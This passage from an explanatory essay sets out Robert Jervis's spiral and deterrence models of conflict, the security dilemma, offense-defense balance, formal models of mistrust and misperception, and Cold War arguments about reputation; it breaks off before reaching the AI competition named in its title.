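# The spiral model and the deterrence model: explaining threat perception in the Cold War and in US-China competition over AI

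## What do the spiral model and the deterrence model claim?

The spiral model and the deterrence model are opposing accounts of how states come into conflict. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) set them out in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a book about how leaders misread one another. In the spiral model, a state makes threats to protect itself, the threats frighten a rival that wants only security, and both grow more hostile. In the deterrence model, concessions or visible weakness lead an expansionist state to demand more, until war results. A government that applies the wrong model to its rival can cause the war it hoped to avoid.

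Jervis came to the subject through an argument about the Cold War. Critics of American policy, among them the psychologist Charles Osgood, held that the United States had mistaken a defensive Soviet Union for an aggressive one, and that the forces the Americans built in response gave the Soviets good reason for alarm. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, recalls in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022) that Jervis never thought the Soviet-American conflict was unreal. But Jervis thought the defenders of deterrence had assumed Soviet hostility without demonstrating it. He could not get the Soviet records that might have settled whether they were right, so he took up the more general question of how states perceive each other.

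### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Both models start from what political scientists call international anarchy, which means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. A state whose rival breaks a treaty can rely only on its own strength and its allies, because no court can force the rival to comply as it could a firm that broke a contract.

Anarchy causes trouble even among states that have no wish to attack anyone. To show why, Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, borrowed a story from Rousseau about a stag hunt. A group of hunters will trap a stag if every one of them stays at his post, but any of them can slip away to catch a rabbit. All of them rank the outcomes in the same order:

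1. Everyone cooperates and shares the stag. Among states, this is mutual disarmament.
2. One hunter takes a rabbit while the others stay at their posts. Among states, he is the one who keeps his arms while the others disarm.
3. Everyone chases rabbits. Among states, this is an arms race with a high risk of war.
4. One hunter stays at his post while another runs off. Among states, he is the one who disarms while the others keep their arms.

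The hunters all have the same first choice, but they may still fail to achieve it. A hunter who doubts his neighbors will go for the rabbit to avoid the worst outcome. If he voices his doubts, the neighbors start to doubt him too. Jervis added that states are worse off than the hunters because leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighbor that is content today may not be in ten years.

There is also the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is rare in private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward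 Grey, objected that German naval superiority would expose Britain to conquest, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. The German fleet was indeed an anti-British weapon, but the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups that live side by side but are not united under a higher authority must worry about being attacked and dominated. They therefore gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on."

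Herbert Butterfield, an English historian, reached a very similar idea at about the same time and published it in *History and Human Relations* (1951). In Booth and Wheeler's reading (*Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, 2008), Herz thought that fear created a structure of conflict between groups, whose basic predicament was to "kill or perish", while Butterfield traced the fear to a failure of imagination. People know that their own intentions are peaceful, Butterfield thought, and cannot grasp how those intentions could look threatening to the other side. He called this condition "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described life without government as a war of all against all. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual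 suspicion, and Herz disagreed with him.

### The spiral model

In the spiral model, the rival is a security-seeking state, which prefers the existing order to the sacrifices and risks of expanding, if it can be safe. Such a state may still be dissatisfied. Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that few states are content, and that almost all will improve their position at others' expense when doing so takes almost no sacrifice or risk. An expansionist state differs in its willingness to make strenuous and dangerous efforts.

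The state that makes the threats has misread the other, and often both sides make this mistake. Suppose one state sees a neighbor arming for protection and thinks it is preparing to attack. The first state makes a threat or arms in turn, expecting the neighbor to back down. The neighbor had no plan to attack, but now it has a reason to be afraid. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, describes what happens next in his MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Out of fear or anger, the neighbor widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state concludes that its threat was too mild and makes a stronger one, and the neighbor responds in kind. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

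In a spiral, each government takes its own peaceful intentions for granted and assumes the other side can see them. Jervis thought this assumption caused much of the harm, because a government that believes its good intentions are already plain will read the other side's alarm as hostility. The model implies that concessions and reassurance are safer policies than threats, but they can work only if the governments first recognize that they may be in a spiral.

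Scholars do not fully agree on whether a spiral requires misperception. Jervis said in a 2014 interview, which Booth and Wheeler cite in their H-Diplo essay, that he regarded the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the dilemma as the model's "rational foundation". Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates the two. He reserves "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception, and uses "security dilemma" for conflicts in which a state knows that its measures threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. The distinction affects the remedy, because better understanding can correct a misperception but helps much less when two states have read each other correctly and still cannot both be safe.

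The standard illustration of the spiral model is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. After the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia, Russia mobilized to support Serbia, and Germany, which feared a war on two fronts, declared war on Russia and then on France. According to the model, each government saw its own preparations as defensive and its neighbors' as a threat.

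Historians dispute that reading. The German historian Fritz Fischer blamed Germany, which on this view was making a grab for world power. According to a Mises Daily review of a book about him, Butterfield rejected the idea that Germany alone was to blame and stressed that it had good reason to fear Russia's growing strength. Jervis wrote 25 years after his chapter that scholars had still not settled whether the First World War grew out of a security dilemma. The events of 1914 therefore illustrate well how a spiral would work, but they are weak evidence that spirals cause great wars.

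### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model, the rival is an expansionist state, which would make sacrifices and take risks to expand even if it were safe. Jervis's example is Nazi Germany, which was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to remake the world according to its values. Booth and Wheeler point out in their H-Diplo essay that Herz also used Nazi Germany to show that ambition rather than fear can drive aggression, and that his own idea, the security dilemma, therefore does not explain every conflict.

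The name "deterrence model" can confuse newcomers because deterrence is ordinarily a policy, in which one state dissuades another from attacking by threatening to inflict losses that outweigh the gains. Jervis wrote only of "deterrence". Van Evera added the word "model" because the ideas Jervis grouped under that heading form an explanation of how wars start. He found that this explanation involves two mistakes, one on each side.

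In the deterrence model, a state first errs by making a concession that it expects to satisfy a rival and improve its behavior. The rival believes that its threats extracted the concession and that more threats will extract more, so it makes new demands. At some point the conceding state changes course and announces that it will fight over the next demand. The rival has seen it back down before, so it dismisses the warning, goes too far and starts a war. The rival's mistake is to underestimate its opponent's resolve, the willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. On this view, states should be firm from the start, because threats are safer than concessions and an unyielding policy best preserves the peace.

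The usual illustration of the deterrence model is the Munich agreement of September 1938. Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, hoping this would satisfy Hitler. In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Britain responded by promising to defend Poland, but Hitler invaded Poland that September.

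In a later article, *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis named the spiral and deterrence models after the First and Second World Wars, according to the reading notes at adambrown.info. In the First World War model, states exaggerate each other's hostility when they could bridge their differences. In the Second World War model, aggressors underestimate how willing the defenders of the existing order are to fight. Although the models are opposed, both describe a government that adopts a policy because it expects the other side to become more cooperative, only for the other side to become less so.

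### When the choice between them matters

Neither model covers every dispute, because rewards and threats do not always have opposite effects. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout sorts the possibilities into four cases. "Rewards" here include concessions, and "threats" include actual punishment.

| Effect of rewards on the rival | Effect of threats on the rival | Result of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|
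| Behaves better | Behaves better | No wrong choice: either policy succeeds |
| Behaves worse | Behaves worse | No right choice: either policy fails |
| Behaves better | Behaves worse | Threats start a spiral |
| Behaves worse | Behaves better | Concessions bring new demands |

A government gains little from knowing which model fits if threats and rewards would both work, or if neither would. When both work, it may still prefer the cheaper policy, but picking the other will not cause a disaster. When neither works, switching between them will not help. The knowledge becomes vital when only one of them works, because the wrong policy makes the rival more dangerous, and the natural reaction to failure is to do more of the same, which makes things worse still. Van Evera thinks that this happens often.

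Jervis meant the two models to apply to different opponents, not to compete as general laws of international politics. In a passage of his 1976 book reproduced by the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of student notes, he wrote that the effect of threats and friendly gestures "depends to a large extent on the other's intentions", and on how the other perceives the state that makes them. A person can therefore believe without contradiction that threats were wrong for one rival and right for another. Some rivals fit neither model neatly, since a state can be both frightened and expansionist, but even then the argument is about what the rival wants.

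Jervis had already reached this diagnosis eight years before the book, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He argued that spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence disagreed so sharply about the Cold War because of "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions", not because of differences in their values, methods or general views of international relations. He complained that the spiral theorists had offered little or no evidence for their assumption that the Soviet Union basically accepted the existing order and acted aggressively out of fear of the West. He also faulted the supporters of deterrence for assuming Soviet hostility, so his position was that both camps had based elaborate policy advice on an unproved belief about the Soviet Union.

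A government may have to act before it has proof of what its rival intends. Booth and Wheeler divide its task into interpretation, judging what the rival's military moves are for, and response, deciding whether to deter or reassure. Britain faced both problems in the mid-1930s, when it was unsure what the new Nazi government wanted. Confronting Germany's growing military power might intensify the nationalism that the humiliation of the Treaty of Versailles had already stirred up, but accepting German rearmament to reassure Berlin might leave Britain behind in an arms race.

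British politicians who had access to much the same news disagreed about Hitler. Winston Churchill warned of the danger soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939, as Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo note in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. In Jervis's view, Churchill was no more open-minded than Chamberlain. He handled the evidence much as Chamberlain did, fitting each new German move into what he already believed, and that belief happened to be correct.

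## How can two states that want only security end up as enemies?

In 1903 a British officer wrote a memorandum on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain ruled India and feared that Russia might one day march on it. Jervis quotes the officer's three possible outcomes. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a "considerable defensive advantage". If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage". If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The officer recommended building. He never mentioned the option of neither country building, and he called a railway defensive if it was British but offensive if it was Russian.

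A spiral could start from reasoning like this. Suppose that both countries want only to keep what they have:

1. Britain builds the railway so that it can move troops quickly if Russia attacks.
2. Russian officials notice that the line could also carry British troops toward Russian territory. They cannot be sure that Britain will never use it that way.
3. Russia builds a line of its own or moves more soldiers to the border. Its officials regard this as a precaution.
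4. British officials know that they planned no attack, so they see no innocent reason for the Russian move. They decide that Russia wants India after all, and they send more troops.

The British did sometimes reason as in step 4. In 1906 they rejected a Russian protest about their activities in a district of Persia. The district could matter strategically to Russia, they replied, only if Russia wished to attack the Indian frontier or to make Britain think that it would. They had turned Russia's complaint into evidence against Russia. (Russia really was expanding in Central Asia, so the episode illustrates the reasoning without proving that both sides wanted only security.)

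After step 4 the sequence can begin again, with more troops on the border and less trust on each side. It is most dangerous late in a conflict. In his article on war and misperception, Jervis warned that leaders may come to see war as inevitable and then see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

### Arms that protect can also attack

Part of the explanation is structural and would hold even if every official reasoned perfectly. As with the British navy, most arms that protect a state can also threaten its neighbors, so even neighbors who aren't paranoid may arm in response. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) modeled an arms race mathematically and found that when states are unsure of each other's aims, a buildup can rationally increase fear without any psychological bias. An expansionist state would want more weapons too,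 so a new weapons program is some evidence of expansionist aims unless security-seeking states would be just as likely to start one.

A state has more reason to worry when it would lose more by trusting the wrong neighbor. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and restless peoples within them. If it had waited that long, it would already have been in grave danger, so it claimed a right to intervene in its neighbors' affairs. Austria threatened others more than Britain did, but their different positions are enough to explain this, even if Austria was no greedier.

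Some states expand to make themselves safer. A government may seize or control neighboring land as a buffer, which it must then protect too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new area that Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways of India. "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India," he said. Such expansion would look much like conquest for its own sake to a neighbor in its path.

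### Why governments overlook the fear they cause

The structural problem is harder to manage because leaders often assume, as Jervis observed, that their peaceful aims are already plain. A government that knew its new railway would alarm Russia could at least expect a Russian response and avoid mistaking it for a sign of hostility.

His example comes from the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. When Senator Tom Connally asked whether a nation with no aggressive plans had no cause to fear it, Acheson agreed, and added that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical saying that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this logic, the Soviet Union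 could not object to NATO without admitting that it had aggressive plans.

Acheson was trying to get a treaty ratified, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he privately believed. But the exchange shows that two senior politicians could present the argument in public as common sense. Attitudes later changed. Jervis reported in 1978 that 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand.

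In his MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Van Evera divides the psychological explanation into three beliefs. A government thinks its own conduct is milder than it is, believes the other side forced it into any harshness it does admit, and assumes the other side knows all this. If those beliefs were true, the other side's hostility could only be malice or a bluff, and the sensible answer to a bluff is to stand firm. A government that wants only security can therefore persuade itself to make threats.

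Van Evera adds two explanations that do not depend on individual psychology, one of which is nationalism. States teach a flattering version of their own history, largely to encourage patriotism and self-sacrifice. Citizens and leaders who grow up with that version may not know that their country harmed its neighbor, so they cannot see why the neighbor holds a grievance or fears being harmed again. Van Evera recommends that states stop sugar-coating how they have treated others.

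The other explanation is a mistaken belief that threatened states usually give in. Political scientists call giving in "bandwagoning" and resisting, by arming or finding allies, "balancing". A government that expects bandwagoning will threaten its rival on purpose. In lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera argues that great powers balance much more than they bandwagon, but that military organizations sometimes spread the opposite belief. He cites the "risk theory" of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built up the German navy before 1914. Tirpitz reasoned that if the German fleet were strong enough to cripple the Royal Navy, Britain would avoid a fight and become more accommodating. Instead, Britain built more ships and settled its quarrels with France and Russia.

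The remedy depends on which of these errors a government is making. Tirpitz knew he was threatening Britain but misjudged how it would respond, so a better theory of how states respond to threats might have helped him. American leaders instead needed a better understanding of China in 1950, when they sent troops toward the Yalu River, the border between Korea and China. According to Van Evera, they failed to realize that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces far from the river.

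### Jervis's four worlds

Even a government that understands the security dilemma may be unable to escape it. In 1978 Jervis argued that whether it can depends largely on the weapons and geography of the time.

One is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough, each reply can be smaller than the last, and the arms race dies down. If it takes two dollars, each reply must be larger. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. When striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

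The other feature is distinguishability, or whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, can hold off an invader but can't be used to invade another country. A state that can build fortresses instead of buying heavy mobile guns can protect itself without frightening its neighbors, and they can see that it has made this choice.

The two features combine into four possible worlds, and Jervis gave a nuclear example of each. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offense and defense. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on its ability to retaliate. A weapon useful only for retaliation therefore counts as defensive. A weapon that could destroy the other side's missiles counts as offensive, and so does a shield that could protect its owner's cities, because either might let its owner attack without suffering retaliation.

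| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Doubly dangerous. Security-seeking states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Example: both sides rely on land-based missiles that carry several warheads each. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides can often be safe. Example: both sides rely on well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. | 
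| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines, but each is very good at hunting the other's submarines. | Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other cannot find. |

The number of warheads on each missile affects whether striking first gives an advantage. If each missile carries one warhead, and an attacker needs more than one to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo, the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile carries several warheads, one missile can destroy several, which gives the advantage to whoever fires first. When both sides keep their missiles on submarines, neither side's missiles threaten the other's. A state that wanted to attack would need anti-submarine forces, which a state that did not want to attack could choose not to build.

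Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to a world in which defense has the advantage but observers cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies and mobile guns that generally support fortifications can also support an attack.

Which of the four worlds a state is in depends on what leaders believe as well as on the weapons. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, like Prussia's wars of the 1860s and 1870s. Germany in particular thought it had to defeat one of its two large neighbors quickly before turning to the other. But trenches and machine guns had given the defender an overwhelming advantage. Leaders behaved as if they were in the doubly dangerous world. Jervis argued that if they had understood the defender's advantage, Europe would have been in the doubly stable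 world, and each army would have rushed to its own trenches instead of toward the enemy's territory.

Some diplomats doubted that anyone could tell offensive from defensive weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Some examples support him. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range. Fortifications can also help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once German forts kept the French army out of Germany.

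Jervis answered that a rough comparison is often good enough. His test was whether a state would still want a weapon if its rival had none. France in 1940 needed tanks because Germany had them, but Germany would have needed tanks even if France had none, because nothing else could break through the French lines. The test works well for tanks and forts but badly for warships and tactical aircraft, which are among the arms rivals have most often argued about.

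### How much mistrust can peace survive?

Two MIT economists, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, present a small game that puts numbers on these ideas. Two states each choose, at the same moment, whether to act peacefully or with hostility. A security-seeking state receives these payoffs:

| | Rival acts peacefully | Rival acts with hostility |
|---|---|---|
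| **State acts peacefully** | 1 | −l |
| **State acts with hostility** | g | 0 |

The first-strike gain, g, is what a state gets by attacking a peaceful rival. It is less than 1, so a security-seeking state prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. The loss, l, is what a state suffers if it stays peaceful and the rival strikes. An expansionist state in this game always acts with hostility. Neither state knows which kind of rival it faces. Mistrust, m, is the probability each assigns to the other being expansionist.

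Suppose that a security-seeking state expects any other security-seeking state to act peacefully. If it acts peacefully too, it can expect (1 − m) × 1 − m × l. If it acts with hostility, it can expect (1 − m) × g. Peaceful behavior is at least as good as long as

m ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)).

With l = 1 and g = 0.5, the limit is 1/3, so two security-seeking states can keep the peace if each thinks there is at most a one-in-three chance that the other is expansionist. If a new weapon raises the first-strike gain, g, to 0.8, the limit falls to 1/6. Two states that each put the chance at one in four can then no longer keep the peace, although neither has changed its aims or its opinion of the other. A greater loss from a rival's first strike, l, also lowers the limit. If g is 0.5 and l rises from 1 to 3, the limit falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

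Low mistrust makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects hostility from the other, whether or not the other wants only security, hostility is still the best reply, just as a hunter in Rousseau's stag hunt should chase a rabbit if he expects everyone else to do so.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky next let one state act first while the other watches, and the watcher sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. Suppose that mistrust starts at 0.1, well below the limit of 1/3, and that the watcher misreads 10 percent of peaceful acts. Of 100 possible rivals, 10 are expansionist, and all of them look hostile. The other 90 are peaceful, but 9 of them look hostile by mistake. So 19 rivals look hostile, and 10 of those are expansionist. One hostile-looking act therefore raises mistrust from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53. This is above the limit, so the watcher responds with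 hostility, even though the other state may have acted peacefully.

Better intelligence makes misreadings rarer but increases the mistrust each one causes. If the watcher misreads only 5 percent of peaceful acts instead of 10, a hostile-looking act is stronger evidence of hostile aims and raises mistrust to about 0.69.

### When a misreading lasts

The outcome then depends on whether the state that acted peacefully learns that its rival misread it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this in a repeated game where the two states take turns moving first.

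Two states that want only security eventually settle into peace if each always knows how the other read its acts. When a state's peaceful act looks hostile to its rival, the state knows why the rival has turned against it and does not take this as proof of bad aims. It therefore keeps acting peacefully until the rival reads one of its acts correctly. One correct reading is enough to convince the rival that the state wants only security, because in the model hostile acts never look peaceful.

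Governments rarely know this much. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of a border skirmish. One country may put it down to a hotheaded lieutenant and the other to a change of strategy, and neither can see which explanation its rival has accepted. When misreadings are private in this way, a single one at the start can trap two security-seeking states in permanent conflict. With mistrust at 0.1, l = 1 and a 5 percent chance of misreading, it happens as follows:

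1. State A acts peacefully. State B misreads the act, and its mistrust rises to 0.69.
2. In the next round B goes first and acts with hostility.
3. A does not know that B misread it. It allows for the possibility, so its own mistrust rises only to about 0.53. But a state that goes first in this version of the game will act peacefully only if its mistrust is below about 0.47, so A turns hostile too.
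4. B sees A's hostility and learns nothing from it, because even a security-seeking A would now behave this way. Neither state has any reason to change its mind, and the conflict continues forever.

With a 10 percent chance of misreading, the same mistake would not trap the two states. A would more readily attribute B's hostility to a misreading, so its mistrust would reach only about 0.37. That is below the limit for going first, which would be about 0.44, so A would try peace again. In this example, the states get trapped only when misreadings are so rare that each side rules them out too quickly.

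Permanent conflict is an extreme result, and it depends partly on the extreme assumption that states care only about the current round. Neither state will therefore risk a peaceful act now to win trust later. In a two-round game that Kydd studied, states do look ahead, and security-seeking states can sometimes reassure each other even when mistrust starts high. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that a farsighted leader could break a trap. They point to Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long a symbol of white rule, at the 1995 World Cup.

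Conflict also ends if memories are short. In another version of the game, each generation of leaders knows only what the other side did last, so leaders who inherit a conflict do not know how it began. The longer the two sides have dealt with each other, the more chances a conflict has had to start by accident, and the weaker the evidence it gives about the rival's aims. Eventually a security-seeking state tries peace again, and peace lasts until the next misreading. With mistrust at 0.1 and l = 1, these attempts at peace come every 2 rounds if the chance of misreading is 10 percent, every 3 rounds if it is 5 percent, and every 12 rounds if it is 1 percent.

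Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars from 1851 onward, with periods of peace between them. Conservatives read the riots that followed the murder of a Liberal leader in 1948 as a move against them, and their reaction led to a much larger war, which ended in a power-sharing agreement in 1957. The history fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that Conservatives had feared the Liberals would soon be strong enough to shut them out of power for good, which is a reason to fight even if neither side has misread the other.

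*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds private messages between leaders to the short-memory game. A leader can give something up to assure the other side of peaceful intentions, but an expansionist leader can give up the same amount to send a false assurance. With these messages, conflicts between security-seeking groups start less often but last just as long. If messages sometimes leak, a leaked success can lead to permanent peace, while a leaked failure can make later leaders more suspicious and prolong the conflict. This result seems to differ from the finding that openness corrects misreadings because leaders who learn that an earlier attempt at peace failed do not necessarily learn that a misunderstanding caused the failure.

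### How common are these conflicts?

In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, quoted by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd concluded that spirals between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". He reasoned that states learn about each other and are more likely to reach correct beliefs than incorrect ones. If so, in most pairs of enemies the two states have judged each other accurately, and at least one of them is expansionist.

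Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds when states meet once but not when they deal with each other indefinitely. In the short-memory game, each conflict lasts longer as private misreadings become rarer, so the share of time that two security-seeking states spend in conflict does not fall to zero. It does fall to zero if mistrust and misreadings decline together. Better intelligence about a rival's actions would therefore not be enough unless each side's beliefs about the other's aims also changed.

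The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Kydd asked what share of all conflicts are spirals between security seekers, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky calculated how much of their time such states spend in conflict. With the numbers used above, where one state in ten is expansionist and l = 1, two security-seeking states in the short-memory game spend about 6 percent of their time in conflict, however rare misreadings become. Such pairs make up 81 percent of all pairs. If the other 19 percent are always in conflict, spirals between security seekers account for about a fifth of all conflict. That is a minority, as Kydd expected, but better information would not eliminate it.

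The share is sensitive to the assumptions. If one state in five is expansionist and l = 3, the share rises to about 45 percent. Counting real wars would be a better test than choosing numbers for a model, but a researcher would have to know what each government wanted, and historians still disagree about that even for 1914.

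## When do concessions make an opponent bolder?

If Kydd is right that most enemies have judged each other correctly, many governments face a rival that wants to expand. Reassuring such a rival is risky, because it may treat a concession as a sign that it can get more.

### From a concession to a war

Suppose an expansionist state wants its neighbor's land but does not know how much the neighbor would give up before fighting. It thinks the neighbor's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The true limit is 70.

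1. The rival demands 40. The neighbor agrees because it expects this to satisfy the rival.
2. The rival now knows that the limit is at least 40. Beforehand it saw a 40 percent chance that the neighbor would give up as much as 60. Now it sees a chance of 40 in 60, or about 67 percent.
3. The rival demands another 20.
4. The neighbor realizes that nothing will satisfy the rival and decides to give up no more. Its limit has dropped from 70 to 40, and it warns that it will fight.
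5. The rival reasons that a neighbor with a limit of 70 would give the same warning, in the hope of keeping its land. It ignores the warning and attacks, and the neighbor fights.

The numbers are invented, but step 2 follows the formal models of reputation that *Revisiting Reputation* (Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2015) describes. In those models, only the less resolute states accept a given demand, so a rival that sees a state accept can safely demand more.

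This war requires both of the mistakes that Van Evera identified. The neighbor would probably not have conceded without its false hope, and the rival would have stopped at 40 if it had believed the warning. The rival's mistake is easy to make because its estimate in step 2 was sound at the time. The neighbor would have given up the extra 20 if the new demand had not changed its mind.

A rival can also believe the warning and still underestimate its opponent's determination. Jervis (1982) writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted they would keep fighting once Poland was beaten. Japanese leaders likewise knew that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war with the United States, but many expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. British and American leaders did little to correct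 these beliefs because their own determination seemed obvious to them.

### When is conceding dangerous?

Plenty of concessions do settle disputes. In his MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Van Evera gives four conditions that make a bad result more likely.

Concessions can make an opponent bolder when it is an aggressor and knows it. Such a state usually assumes that others know it too, so it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Its demands are partly a test of whether others have recognized its aims. Nazi Germany is the obvious example. Van Evera contrasts it with the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II, which he thinks forgot its aggressive acts as soon as it committed them. A state like that may see a concession as something it was owed and a refusal as an unprovoked insult, so conceding to it may be safer than standing firm.

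It also matters whether the rival thinks its claim is legitimate. If a state gives in to a claim that the rival considers baseless, the rival will conclude that pressure worked and could work again on any other subject. Giving in to a claim that the rival considers just sets a narrower precedent, although the two sides may disagree about how narrow it is. Argentina regarded the Falkland Islands as an illegitimate British colony. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had negotiated over such places instead of using force, most recently in Rhodesia. Argentina invaded in 1982, and Britain sent a task force that retook the islands. *What American Credibility Myth* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) explains that the British did not see their earlier retreats as a precedent because they did not think of the Falklands as a colony.

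Conceding to a strong state is riskier than conceding to a weak one, because a strong state can more easily believe that its threats were the reason for the concession. When the United States agreed in 1977 to hand over the Panama Canal, Panama could hardly conclude that the Americans were afraid of its army.

The last condition is that the concession adds to the rival's power. At Munich, Germany gained the Sudetenland, which contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so the rest of the country became much easier to take. This danger does not depend on what the rival thinks of its opponent's resolve, because a state that had no further plans might form some once it could carry them out.

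The first two conditions depend on whether the rival thinks of itself as an aggressor and whether it believes its own claims. These are much harder for a government to know than the rival's strength or the military value of a piece of land, which it can estimate fairly well.

### Dominoes and nuclear weapons

American governments extended this reasoning well beyond a single rival and a single border. President Eisenhower argued in 1954 that if Vietnam fell to communism, other countries would follow like dominoes. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, later called the domino theory "the primary factor motivating the actions" of both administrations, in an interview quoted in Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on the Cold War and Dominos*.

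Part of the theory was Van Evera's point about power, that a communist Vietnam could help communists in neighboring countries. The other part was about reputation: if the United States gave up in Vietnam, the Soviet Union would supposedly expect it to give up in Berlin too. The reputation argument depends on a much stronger version of the deterrence model, because one state wins the concession, another draws the conclusion, and the next dispute is on another continent. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan*, break the claim into three assumptions: a new challenger must revise its opinion of the defender after watching the first crisis, apply that opinion to a different crisis, and change its behavior as a result.

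Officials took the argument about reputation very seriously. In a 1965 memo cited by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, the Defense Department attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation and 30 percent to the strategic and humanitarian benefits of saving South Vietnam. Haggard and Kang (2025) trace the concern partly to America's weak position in East Asia, where important governments did not fully accept the United States and it therefore felt that it had to protect its reputation as a guarantor. Twenty years after the memo, Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that damage to the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan.

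Nuclear weapons made reputation seem even more important. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which McNamara adopted in the 1960s, the United States would deter an attack by being able to destroy half of the Soviet population and industry in response. Nobody seriously doubted that it could. But Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, write that many officers and strategists doubted a president could convince Moscow that he would accept the certain destruction of the United States to punish an invasion of Western Europe.

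He could not prove it in advance, so his conduct in smaller conflicts seemed the best available evidence. "Face is one of the few things worth fighting over," the strategist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966, quoted in Foreign Affairs' *Credibility Trap* (2024). Schelling thought that even the 30,000 American deaths in Korea were "undoubtedly worth it" for their effect on Soviet expectations.

A smaller group of strategists favored "finite deterrence." They thought a few hundred nuclear weapons would probably be enough, because Soviet leaders feared nuclear war as much as American leaders did. They believed that the mere possibility of retaliation would prevent an attack, and that the United States had much less need to prove its resolve in places like Vietnam.

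### What Moscow learned from American defeats

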